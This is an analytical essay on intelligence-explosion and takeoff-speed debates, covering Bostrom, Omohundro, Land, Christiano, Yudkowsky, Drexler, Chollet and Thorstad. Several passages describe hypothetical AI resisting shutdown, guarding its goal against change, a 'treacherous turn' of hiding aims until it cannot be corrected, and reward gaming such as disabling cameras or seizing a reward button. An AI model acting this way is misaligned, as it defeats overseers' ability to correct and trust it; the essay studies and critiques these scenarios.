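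Hoffman shows that if recalcitrance, R, grows in direct proportion to intelligence, I, the two cancel out and intelligence rises in a straight line instead of exploding. Benthall (2017) bases a critique of Bostrom on this case in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, since Bostrom expects it to rise for brain emulations once the easy improvements are gone. Benthall also makes a more specific argument about prediction. A machine can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It needs evidence to choose better starting assumptions, and it has to get its data from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a machine could not cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting itself. These limits are real, but Benthall does not show that a human-level machine would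 start anywhere near them, and a machine with money could buy hardware and collect data.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might instead drop at around the human level. A single missing insight might be all that held a system back. Its owners could buy far more computing power as soon as it proved useful. A machine that learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but much faster, could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. A participant in the reading group for which *Superintelligence 6* was written asked why such a system would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still learning to read. Developers of language models have trained them on vast amounts of text from the start, so that jump can no longer happen at the human level.

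*Superintelligence 6* places the most doubtful step before the crossover, the point at which a project contributes more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. People may well invest heavily in a promising project, but that is far from enough to reach the crossover, and more money may not even speed up progress much. The guide compares funding for renewable energy, which jumped at the start of the 1980s, with several measures of the technology's performance, and finds surprisingly little relationship. The comparison is quick and covers only one field, but Bostrom gives no figures for how far away the crossover is. Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on much the same point.

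If a project did cross over first, a modest lead might give it what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. He imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence. A leader six months ahead of its nearest rival would reach superintelligence three months before the rival reached the crossover. In six races between the superpowers, for technologies such as the atomic bomb and the first satellites, the gap between first and second ranged from about one month to 60. All of these gaps are longer than a takeoff of days, so a rival would be unlikely to catch up in a fast takeoff.

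### A mistaken goal and no time to correct it

The formula does not determine what the machine would do with its advantage, and Yudkowsky insisted that even the fastest takeoff could be good or bad depending on the machine's goals. The pessimistic case combines instrumental drives with the orthogonality thesis.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) introduced the argument about drives. One of his examples is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. From that goal alone, several others follow:

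- The robot cannot play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.
- More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire some, by force if necessary.
- Better algorithms would also help, so it has a reason to study computer science and rewrite its own code.
- If somebody gave it a different goal, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.

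Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted", and does not suppose that the robot feels fear or greed. He also allows for some exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is more careful. He argues that certain intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Benthall lists the aims Bostrom had in mind: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, improving one's thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

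In Good's account, people told the machine to design a better one. If the thesis is right, a machine could have its own reason to do so, whatever its goal. But its interest in keeping that goal could also give it a reason not to build a successor, if it could not be sure the successor would share the goal. This is the kind of motivational defeater that Chalmers described.

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims only that intelligence and final goals could in principle be combined more or less freely, not that all goals are equally likely or that developers will usually choose bad ones. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares his successive wordings and quotes an exception he allowed, that a mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence. The thesis, which Land rejected, rules out Yudkowsky's belief of the 1990s that a machine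 would become good simply by becoming clever enough.

Put together with a fast takeoff, these claims give the following argument:

1. Programmers give a machine a final goal that differs from what they meant, perhaps only slightly.
2. The machine becomes far more intelligent. It may come to understand perfectly well what they meant, but understanding does not make it want the same thing.
3. The machine has a reason to keep its goal and to stop anyone from changing it.
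4. If the takeoff is slow, people have time to notice the mistake while they are still able to correct it. If it is fast, the machine may be too powerful by the time they notice.

In a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The outcome would depend entirely on preparations already made. A takeoff over months or years would leave some time to respond, though not enough to be confident that the response would work.

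These theses give step 1 the least support. Orthogonality makes a bad goal possible, but showing that one is likely takes further argument, such as Yudkowsky's claim that human values are complicated and easy to get slightly wrong. Step 3 assumes a machine that pursues a stable goal and plans far enough ahead to see that people might change it, which need not be true of every capable system. Step 3 also favours people who get the goal right, since a good goal could survive many rounds of self-improvement, just as Chalmers expected machines that valued scientific progress to build successors that valued it too.

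The danger does not depend entirely on speed. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with a bad goal behaves well while it is weak, because it understands that people would otherwise correct it, and acts on the goal only once they can't. Even a takeoff lasting years might then give no useful warning, and the experiments on weaker systems that Goertzel recommended could be misleading. But the machine would need to understand its situation and hide its aims successfully from the first time it had a reason to. In a slow takeoff, many weaker systems would probably try this first and do it badly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who shared much of Bostrom's concern, later argued that a slower takeoff was more likely.

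## Land against the orthogonality thesis, 2013–2026

Bostrom's warning depends on a machine that keeps the goal its programmers gave it while it becomes far more intelligent than they are. Nick Land agreed with the AI-risk writers about instrumental drives and expected the same explosion, but he thought the machine would abandon any goal people gave it, and he sided with the machine. Starting in 2013, he argued this on Xenosystems, a blog he wrote from Shanghai that was mostly about neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy and the idea of progress.

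### Tools that turn into purposes

Land's post "Against Orthogonality" starts from the drives that Omohundro described, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. Omohundro and Bostrom treat them as means to some further goal. Land replied that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Put together with his other posts, the argument runs as follows:

1. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, everything that living things want for its own sake began as a tool for something else and then outgrew that use.
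2. There are no purposes outside nature. The only goals with a lasting basis are therefore the ones that help with almost anything.
3. Intelligence helps most of all, because it improves the pursuit of every other goal.
4. A mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that serves a goal from outside.
5. In an intelligence explosion, the goals that designers put in will therefore fall away. The explosion is intelligence freeing itself.

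In *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), the blogger Malcolm Pollack accepts that step 1 may be true, and that love, honour and justice may have arisen only because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread. But he calls Land's denial of any purpose beyond nature a statement of faith, because Land could believe it but not know it.

Step 2 fails even if there is no purpose beyond nature. Friendship probably began as a means of survival, but people now value it for its own sake, even when it does nothing for their genes. A value that began as a means is not still only a means because of its origin. If means can become purposes, many real purposes now exist, and most of them are not on Omohundro's list.

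In "Stupid Monsters", Land applied the argument to the paperclip maximiser, the AI-risk writers' standard example of a superintelligence with a worthless goal. He thought an advanced intelligence would have to work on itself, and would therefore examine what it wanted as well as how to get it. His evidence was that evolution had failed to make human beings care about maximising their genes. Yudkowsky cites the same failure as a reason to expect that aligning an AI will be hard. The example supports both writers insofar as it suggests that a process that shapes a mind for one goal may produce a mind with others. But the goals people ended up with include chess, religion and comfortable retirement, so it gives little reason to think that goals always shift towards intelligence.

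"Pythia Unbound" discusses a story that researchers at Bostrom's institute used as a warning. In the story, people build an AI that only answers questions, and they reward it by pressing a button. When they ask it to cure a disease, it gives them a gene sequence that secretly builds tiny factories under its control. The AI then converts much of the Earth into machines that guard the button and press it as fast as possible, and starts preparing for the expansion of the sun. Land cheers the machine on, but he cannot believe that something so clever would still be devoted to a button.

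### Gandhi and the second pill

AI-risk writers explain the drive to protect one's goals with a story about Gandhi. Somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows the pill would lead him to murder, which he does not want now. For the same reason, an AI with a bad goal would refuse a better one.

In "Will-to-Think", Land replaces the pill with one that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, even radically, in ways he cannot foresee. Only someone who had taken it could follow the reasoning behind the change. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks the answer must be no, and calls any other answer "self-destructively contradictory". In his view, someone who refuses the pill is using thought to defend values while forbidding further thought.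 Land adds that some people will choose to think and others will not, and that the thinkers will win.

The new pill does expose a gap in the old story. Gandhi knew exactly what the first pill would do, but people who learn and reflect often cannot predict how their values will change. Few adults would want their ten-year-old selves to have fixed their values for life.

But Land gives Gandhi only two options. Readers on LessWrong, the forum where many AI-risk writers publish, pointed out that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become cleverer, or first work out what would count as corrupting his values. He could also take a tenth of the dose and see what happened. Land also does not distinguish between two ways the pill might change Gandhi's values. It might help him notice a good reason he had missed, or it might make him cruel as a side effect. Trust in intelligence is a reason to accept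 the first kind of change but not the second, and Gandhi cannot tell which he would get.

The example also fits an intelligence explosion badly because Gandhi would take the pill himself, whereas in an explosion a machine would take it and people would have to live with the result.

Land ends the post by claiming that whatever people consistently want "leads through Pythia", his name for unrestricted machine intelligence, and that Pythia is therefore what they really want. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani attacks this inference in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately rude essay written to be read aloud. Negarestani needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen. In Land's sentence, "want" refers first to a goal, then to something needed for the goal, and finally to a person's true desire.

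Some of Land's readers think that what seems to be a means can be the real goal. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê traces this idea to Nietzsche's will to power. Lê says that people think they seek power for the sake of other ends, when power was the end from the start. This may be true of some people. Showing that it is true of everyone would require evidence that people would give up their other ends for more power, and many people plainly refuse to.

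### Would such minds win?

Land predicts that minds devoted to their own intelligence will win and judges that people should be on their side, but either claim could be true without the other.

The prediction is about which minds will win, so it cannot refute versions of the orthogonality thesis that are only about which minds are possible. Bostrom's thesis is one of these, and so is the weak form in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, which Yudkowsky wrote. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's and argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. Arbital's strong form adds that a mind with a given goal is no harder to build than the goal is to pursue. Yudkowsky argues that if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great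 many, so a mind that simply wanted paperclips should have no special difficulty either.

The AI-risk side also sometimes fails to distinguish what is possible from what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people defend the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then argue as if they had shown that it was likely.

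In spring 2026 lumpenspace, a pseudonymous admirer of Land, restated the argument for LessWrong in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace concedes that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, and denies only that a mind that reflects on itself and keeps improving would stay tied to a crude goal left over from training.

Lumpenspace argues that a crude goal is a burden to maintain. The concept of a paperclip is a rough human idea about bent wire, and a machine with a much deeper understanding of physics would have to keep translating it into new terms. The machine would have to go on caring about paperclips after learning that it did so by accident. It would also have to reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive, while rivals without such a goal pulled ahead.

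The usual reply is that an AI's drives can remain means to some other goal. A patient paperclip maximiser would study science, gather resources and improve itself so that it could make more paperclips later. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher strongly influenced by Land's posts, thinks a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would want much the same things for the first million years or so. Both would turn most of the Earth into computers, speed up the harvesting of the sun's energy and send self-copying probes across the galaxy. They would disagree later about how to use these resources. Competition could thus favour the behaviour Land predicts without removing the goals behind it.

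Suppose one mind devotes everything to growth, and a rival grows in the same way but loses 1% of its resources to paperclips each time the first mind doubles. After 100 doublings the rival has about 37% as much as the leader, and after 500 it has less than 1%. But there isn't room for 500 doublings, since 100 already turn one kilogram of matter into more than half the mass of the sun. A rival with 37% might well lose a war, but growth alone would not have eliminated it. If it made no paperclips until it was safe to, and the translation used almost none of its resources, it would hardly fall behind, though nobody has measured how much the translation would use.

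It is also unclear whether competition rewards intelligence in particular. Another LessWrong post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because something will eventually knock it over. The AIs that win in that post are the ones that get better at existing, and they need not be the cleverest. A reader of lumpenspace's post gave the example of ants, which are enormously successful because they are finely adapted to their surroundings. If small programs can copy themselves using very few resources and adopt useful tricks from one another, huge numbers of simple ones might beat a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with people for control of the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That is a good answer about ants, but programs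 that copy and change themselves within minutes might adapt much faster.

The late appearance of large, independent brains in the history of life is weak evidence for Land's view. He took it as a sign that it is nearly impossible for genes to keep control of an intelligent mind. A simpler explanation is that brains use a lot of energy, and for most animals the extra intelligence doesn't improve survival and reproduction enough to make up for it.

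Several readers thought lumpenspace was attacking a view that nobody held. They said the thesis concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of minds could build, not what grows out of competition. But there was some confusion about what the thesis implies. When one participant polled readers on this, 14 of the 16 who answered chose little or no relationship between intelligence and goals.

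The post lists results that would count against its argument, and these are easier to check than anything Land's own posts offer. Lumpenspace would reconsider if more capable models kept exactly to their training targets as their understanding of the world changed, or if systems that pursued intelligence regularly lost to systems with narrow goals.

### If somebody ends the competition

Step 4 of Land's argument assumes that the competition continues. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which draws heavily on Land, is about competitions that leave everyone worse off. In one of its examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake and each earns $1,000 a month, but their combined pollution would wipe out those profits. They all install filters that cost $300 a month, which leaves each with $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off. His pollution costs every farm $1 a month,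 so he makes $999 while the others make $699. The others have a reason to copy him, and eventually nobody makes a profit.

Alexander thinks that competition eventually eliminates any value that does not help in winning, and Land would agree. People have kept some of those values so far partly because resources were sometimes plentiful and partly because they could coordinate, but Alexander fears that technology will weaken both protections. His conclusion is the opposite of Land's. He wants people to build a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to stop the competition. He therefore sees the intelligence explosion as a danger but also as perhaps the only way to preserve those values.

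Bostrom calls a world with one decision-maker at the top a singleton. Lumpenspace admits that this possibility is the strongest objection, because a machine with a stupid goal would need to win only once, after which it could prevent any rival from arising. Lumpenspace replies in the post that ruling would be difficult, since the machine would have to repair itself, police its own copies and anticipate threats it could not fully model. It would therefore still need to become more intelligent. In the discussion, lumpenspace added that Rome and the British Empire had dominated their worlds and still fallen apart.

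A singleton would need intelligence, but it could still want paperclips, so the question is still whether drives can remain means rather than become ends. The empires are a poor comparison because they depended on millions of people with their own aims, whereas a machine might run on exact copies of itself. Those copies could diverge over a million years, in which case lumpenspace might be right, but Alexander's gardener would then have the same trouble keeping its good values.

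Taylor found a tension in Land's politics. Land wanted states to run like companies and to learn from competing with one another. If one state learned so well that it could work out what competition would have taught it, nobody would gain by leaving, and the competition Land relies on would die out on its own.

### Taylor's middle position

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor (2024) rejects both the orthogonality thesis and Land's alternative, believing that greater intelligence changes an agent's goals without bringing all agents to the same ones. The title extends the geometric metaphor of orthogonality, in which goals are at right angles to intelligence because the two are independent. Land instead describes a "diagonal", which Taylor suggests means that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows.

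Taylor takes the strong form of orthogonality to mean, roughly, that the code for a mind with a given goal should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for the goal, plus a constant. This requires a clean division between what the mind believes and what it wants, and Taylor offers several reasons to doubt that real minds have one.

The most convincing argument concerns the concepts a mind uses to describe the world. Evolution gave people desires for food and social acceptance long before anybody knew physics. Learning physics has left some people unsure how ideas such as free will apply. A more intelligent agent will change its picture of the world again, and its old goals may have no obvious translation into the new picture. MIRI researchers have worked on this problem, and Taylor finds their solutions unsatisfying, though that doesn't rule out a better one.

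Another argument is that behaviour does not reveal where beliefs end and values begin. One person carries an umbrella because she puts the chance of rain at 20% and rates getting wet as a loss of 10. Another puts the chance at 40% and rates getting wet as a loss of 5. Both expect a loss of 2 if they go without an umbrella, so they make the same choice. Taylor reasons that intelligence clearly changes beliefs, and if beliefs and values are so hard to tell apart, it probably changes values too. Taylor considers this one of the weaker arguments. It shows that an observer cannot separate beliefs from values by watching behaviour, but an engineer who writes the program might still store them separately.

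Taylor points out, against Land, that even a perfectly rational agent has some free choices. Reason does not determine what it should believe about claims that no evidence could settle, and any consistent set of preferences is rational under the standard theory of rational choice. Asked how oblique the relationship between intelligence and goals is, Taylor guesses "3 degrees off" the diagonal, which is very close to Land's position, while one reader preferred 60 degrees. Taylor admits that it is unclear what the number measures.

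Taylor compares people who want to influence the far future to people steering a boat in a current, who will get nowhere if they ignore the current or never touch the rudder. The writer Wei Dai replied that in practice this sounds much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Land's. If superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those values resemble human ones, it still matters which kind people build. Taylor answered that current human values cannot survive the transition to superintelligence, so people have less influence over the outcome than Yudkowsky hopes. Even so, Wei Dai seems right about what Taylor's thesis implies. Land's advice to stop trying to influence the outcome makes sense only if every path leads to the same one, which Taylor denies.

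### Winning and being right

Land sometimes presents himself as a mere observer, but he also makes a value judgement that needs its own defence. When Lê remarks in their conversation that whether one is for the process is not really the point, Land answers, "Totally." Yet a little earlier he says that he regards anyone who recommends acceleration as a brother, even a communist. On Xenosystems he wrote more directly that even a dim and confused struggle towards greater intelligence is good.

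Land's main defence is historical. In the post "Hell-Baked", he says that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning that only the ruthless elimination of the less fit has ever produced anything complex. He believes that whatever escapes this pressure decays. The first claim is partly true, since natural selection did produce eyes and brains. But people can value a thing without wanting more of the process that made it, as doctors value the medical knowledge gained from wars and plagues without wanting more of either.

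Negarestani's general objection is that Land mistakes selection for justification, treating whatever survives as deserving and right. Negarestani also distinguishes being selected from being selected for. If a company with clever engineers and an ugly logo wins a market, both survive, but that alone does not show which one helped it win. Land needs to show that selection favors intelligence, not just that intelligent creatures have been among the winners.

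Land could reply that this is the sort of complaint losers make, and that events will show who is right. Negarestani answers that anyone who treats every objection as a symptom of weakness has stopped giving reasons. Like Land, he thinks people should be willing to revise their values drastically instead of defending human nature as it is. But he wants them to do this through criticism that others can follow and correct. In his view, a machine that people can only obey or admire has no claim to their agreement, however capable it is. If a machine could give and respond to reasons, people would owe it recognition and should not treat it as a tool.

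Negarestani shows that losing a fight would not prove humanity's values wrong. The objection is sound, but Land's prediction about who wins could still come true.

Pollack argues against Land from Land's own premises. If nothing outside nature sets a purpose, people are not required to prefer intelligence either, and are free to choose the health and happiness of human societies, or simply to love their neighbours. Land called such aims "monkey business", and Pollack says he is "with the monkeys".

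Lumpenspace has argued that a universe of intelligence would be better than one of paperclips because paperclips are dead residue, while intelligence is the only known process that creates new value. Asked what "value" meant here, lumpenspace said that a valuable universe contains interesting things "as per the judgement of the most intelligent agent available". This is circular, because it lets the most intelligent agent decide whether intelligence is what matters. Many people would still agree that a galaxy full of curious minds seems better than one full of paperclips, but most of them are probably imagining minds that also enjoy things and care about each other, and Land's argument guarantees neither.

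### Where Land and the AI-risk writers agree

Despite their quarrel, Land and the AI-risk writers agree on a lot. Both expect the explosion and the drives, and neither expects a machine to be kind just because it is clever. Lumpenspace warns that a real superintelligence might be cold and indifferent to whether people survive. Most importantly, both think humans would not stay in control of an unrestrained explosion. Land answered the objection that his theory means doom for humanity by saying that this doesn't make the theory false, and Yudkowsky would have to agree.

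Land and defenders of the orthogonality thesis disagree about whether the choices people make before an intelligence explosion matter. If a machine's final goals persist, its first programmers could decide what happens to the whole accessible universe, and a mistake would be permanent. If Land is right, their choices will not last, and trying to choose well only delays the outcome. People who work on the machine's goals will have lost some time if Land is right, but following his advice if he is wrong may lead to a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips.

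People mainly concerned with human survival can take little comfort from Land's position, because a machine that takes the Earth apart to become more intelligent is as deadly as one that does it to make paperclips.

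## Doubts among AI-risk writers and philosophers, 2016–2025

Land and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a superintelligence would want, but both expected it to come from a rapid intelligence explosion. Other people worried about AI without expecting anything so sudden. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose main example is a cleaning robot. If its owners reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might learn to switch off its cameras. All five kinds of problem the paper describes can arise in a machine that never improves itself.

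One of the co-authors was Paul Christiano, who soon became the main defender of a slow takeoff among AI-risk writers.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano accepted that AI would speed up AI research, but not that the speed-up would arrive all at once. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one.
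2. The slightly worse one would already be very valuable, so companies would put it to work as soon as they could.
3. The same goes for self-improvement. Before there is an AI that is great at it, there will be one that is mediocre at it.
4. By the time the great one arrives, the mediocre ones will have sped up both research and the economy, so it will add to growth that is already steep.

Step 2 depends on competition. Christiano reasoned that if a sum of money could train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum could almost certainly have trained one able to transform the world. Somebody would have spent the money to earn six months of enormous profits.

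Christiano also proposed counting a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the 2010s growth rate of 3 to 4%, output takes roughly 20 years to double.

A takeoff can pass this test and still be an explosion. If each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before, lasting 16 years, then eight, four, two, one and so on, output reaches infinity only four years after the four-year doubling ends, but it passes through every intermediate growth rate first. Growth would fail the test if it jumped from 3% a year to a doubling within months.

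*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's essay, points out that his "slow" takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view predicts. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate.

Christiano still thought a slow takeoff would be dangerous. He expected it to give governments and researchers only a few years to react, in a world that was changing very quickly. His 2019 post *What Failure Looks Like* describes how people could lose control gradually. They hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as a drop in reported crime rather than in actual crime, until they can no longer change course.

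### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano online for about two hours. Both agreed that AI would have precursors, but Yudkowsky denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have anything like 95% of the effect. He argued that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions, and that chimpanzees have brains built much like human ones but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

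Christiano's essay had already addressed the comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that evolution was not selecting them for general usefulness, whereas AI companies will try to make their systems as useful as possible at every stage. Yudkowsky replied, correctly, that the human case still shows that a small change in design can open up a great many abilities at once. But it doesn't follow that companies would miss every profitable design in between, since no one was looking for such designs when humans evolved.

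Yudkowsky next objected by returning to his old comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. A tiny improvement can carry the process past its threshold, he argued, so "mediocre" self-improvement might come only days before the great kind. Christiano answered that AI would join a research effort that people already sustain. He asked why machines should overtake people only when they can double their own ability in ten seconds, and not earlier, when doubling it takes them about as long as it takes people. He expected AI first to double the speed of the whole field, then to double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

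This seems to me the better argument as long as people actually use AI for research as it improves.

Christiano conceded the exception. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use it, or could not, and then one day changed their minds.

They also disagreed about whether economic growth would give any warning of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought regulation and habit would keep most AI out of the economy. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay was bureaucratic. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI strong enough to ignore the bureaucracy killed everyone. If he is right, world output will give no warning, and Christiano's test can be settled in Yudkowsky's favour only after everyone is dead. Christiano complained that this view predicted wild events at the end and nothing in particular beforehand.

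### How the forecasts have done

They did find one disagreement that would be resolved sooner. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded their forecasts on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that they had met the standard.

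Christiano had written that this result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on where people put their engineering effort than on steady gains from larger models. But he also called the bet mostly a test of his hunch about a field that he had never worked in and that had attracted little investment. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was so hard that neither model found the right answer.

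The OpenAI team had three people and started only a few months before the contest, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* That resembles Yudkowsky's picture of a small group making a leap in a neglected area. However, the team built on language models that had received years of heavy investment, which is closer to Christiano's picture.

Christiano's forecasts about money have done better. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to grow towards trillions before the end of the process. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has risen enormously since then, though not to that level. Much of the money has gone to the chipmaker Nvidia, which counts against Christiano's forecast that Nvidia would lose its lead.

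He also expected a series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would greatly speed up programming well before any takeover. Developers have since released such a series. World output has come nowhere near doubling in four years, so his main test is still unresolved.

Later forecasters who worried about AI often took positions between those of the two men. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a 2023 summary of a model made for the funder Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff as the time from when AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive work to when it can do all of it. Its author gave a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, 50% that it would take less than three years, and 80% that it would take less than ten.

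### Drexler's AI services

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about when AI would take over AI research. Eric Drexler, who had once proposed confining superhuman machines, questioned whether any single machine had to improve itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) starts from how companies already develop AI. Research consists of many tasks, such as proposing a network design, testing it and adjusting its settings. Drexler argues that AI will gradually automate these tasks, as it will human tasks in general. By 2017 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms.

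Better tools then help to make better tools, but the improvement occurs in the whole system of tools and people. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services, a collection of specialised systems that together can do any task, including developing new services. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he remarks that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

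Drexler's example of a service is translation. An excellent translation system might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. It would have no plans for the future and so no reason to resist being switched off. Drexler supports this with the orthogonality thesis. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with a small goal that ends when the task does, and the instrumental drives need not follow.

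He thought an intelligence explosion was possible and that automated research was the shortest path to one, because a program that rewrites itself would be harder to build. In his view, basic research could run very fast with little supervision while people closely monitored the products that came out of it. He also listed dangers, including bad actors with powerful services and people who used the services to build a dangerous agent.

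Drexler was largely right about how AI would improve. AI companies now automate their research with many models and tools working alongside people, rather than with a single program that rewrites itself in isolation. He was less right about demand. He saw little reason for anyone to build risky, open-ended agents when services could do the same work, but companies now sell general-purpose agents that carry out long projects by themselves. Customers often want to hand over a whole goal, such as making money, without dividing it into tasks and checking each one. This demand weakens his case for safety more than his account of how AI improves.

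### Chollet and the surroundings of intelligence

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejected the explosion altogether in a November 2017 essay that he lists as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky replied the following month in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay at length.

Chollet argued that a mind is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company never acquire language. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Civilisation as a whole develops AI, through books, computers and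 millions of people, and Chollet thought no single AI could do the same, just as no single person can.

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answered that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another, but in reality it is a very good reason. A mind that is good at finding patterns therefore has a broad advantage. This answers Chollet's argument from the theorem, but not his other points.

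Yudkowsky used Go to answer Chollet's argument about the limits of individual minds. People had built up their knowledge of the game over centuries, and no one person could have reinvented it alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of that knowledge in three days by playing against itself. The example refutes any general rule that one system cannot outdo a civilisation. But Go needs no experiments, and Chollet's argument is much stronger for subjects where knowledge has to come from the outside world, as in a drug trial.

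Chollet's best evidence was the history of science. Science also feeds on itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet he judged that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky noted that the world economy has grown exponentially, but broadly agreed about recent science. He blamed human bureaucracies and the need for every new scientist to learn from scratch. An AI that can copy its knowledge would avoid the second problem. He gave little evidence that bureaucracy explains the rest, and discoveries may have become harder to make.

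Despite his doubts, Chollet worried about AI. His March 2018 essay *What Worries Me About AI* warned against using AI to manipulate people.

### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most systematic case against the intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

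**Ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad supports this claim with the study of chip research that Becker also cites. The best reply is that an explosion requires each round of progress to add more research capacity than the next round uses up, which can happen even as ideas become harder to find. On that study's figures, chip research comfortably met this condition. Thorstad's premise is true, but it doesn't establish his conclusion without a measured rate of return.

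**Bottlenecks.** If one part of a process cannot be sped up, it eventually limits the speed of the whole. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but could do no new physical experiments, might speed up AI progress fiftyfold. That is roughly what would happen if 2% of the work could not be sped up, and even faster thinking would then not raise the rate much above fiftyfold. He also guessed that computers a thousand times faster, with the same human researchers, would speed up progress at most fivefold, which corresponds to a fixed share of about 20%. So bottlenecks can prevent a runaway and still allow a century of progress in two years. Thorstad's objection becomes decisive only if the fixed share is large, or if machines cannot find ways around it.

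**Physical limits.** Chips need energy and give off heat, their components are approaching the size of a few atoms, and new factories cost more and more. Nobody in the debate denies that growth must stop somewhere. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to infer that something bounded is harmless, since a supernova's heat is also finite. The existence of limits does not settle whether they lie just above human ability or far beyond it, which is the question that matters.

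**More computing power brings modest gains.** Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. This is his most effective point against people who measure intelligence by counting transistors. If the pattern holds generally, as in Vinge's half-joking law, and research speed depends on ability alone, the self-improvement loop will eventually slow down. However, more hardware can also run more copies of the same artificial researcher, or run each copy faster. More copies can do more research even if none is cleverer, so gains in chess ratings are a poor guide to gains in research.

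Thorstad then argues that the case for an intelligence explosion is weak. In his view, Chalmers's Turing example does not show that the gains would last, and Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden jump might explain a burst of progress but not the continued growth that an explosion needs. These criticisms are fair, but as Chalmers points out, growth has to continue only until machines are far more intelligent than people.

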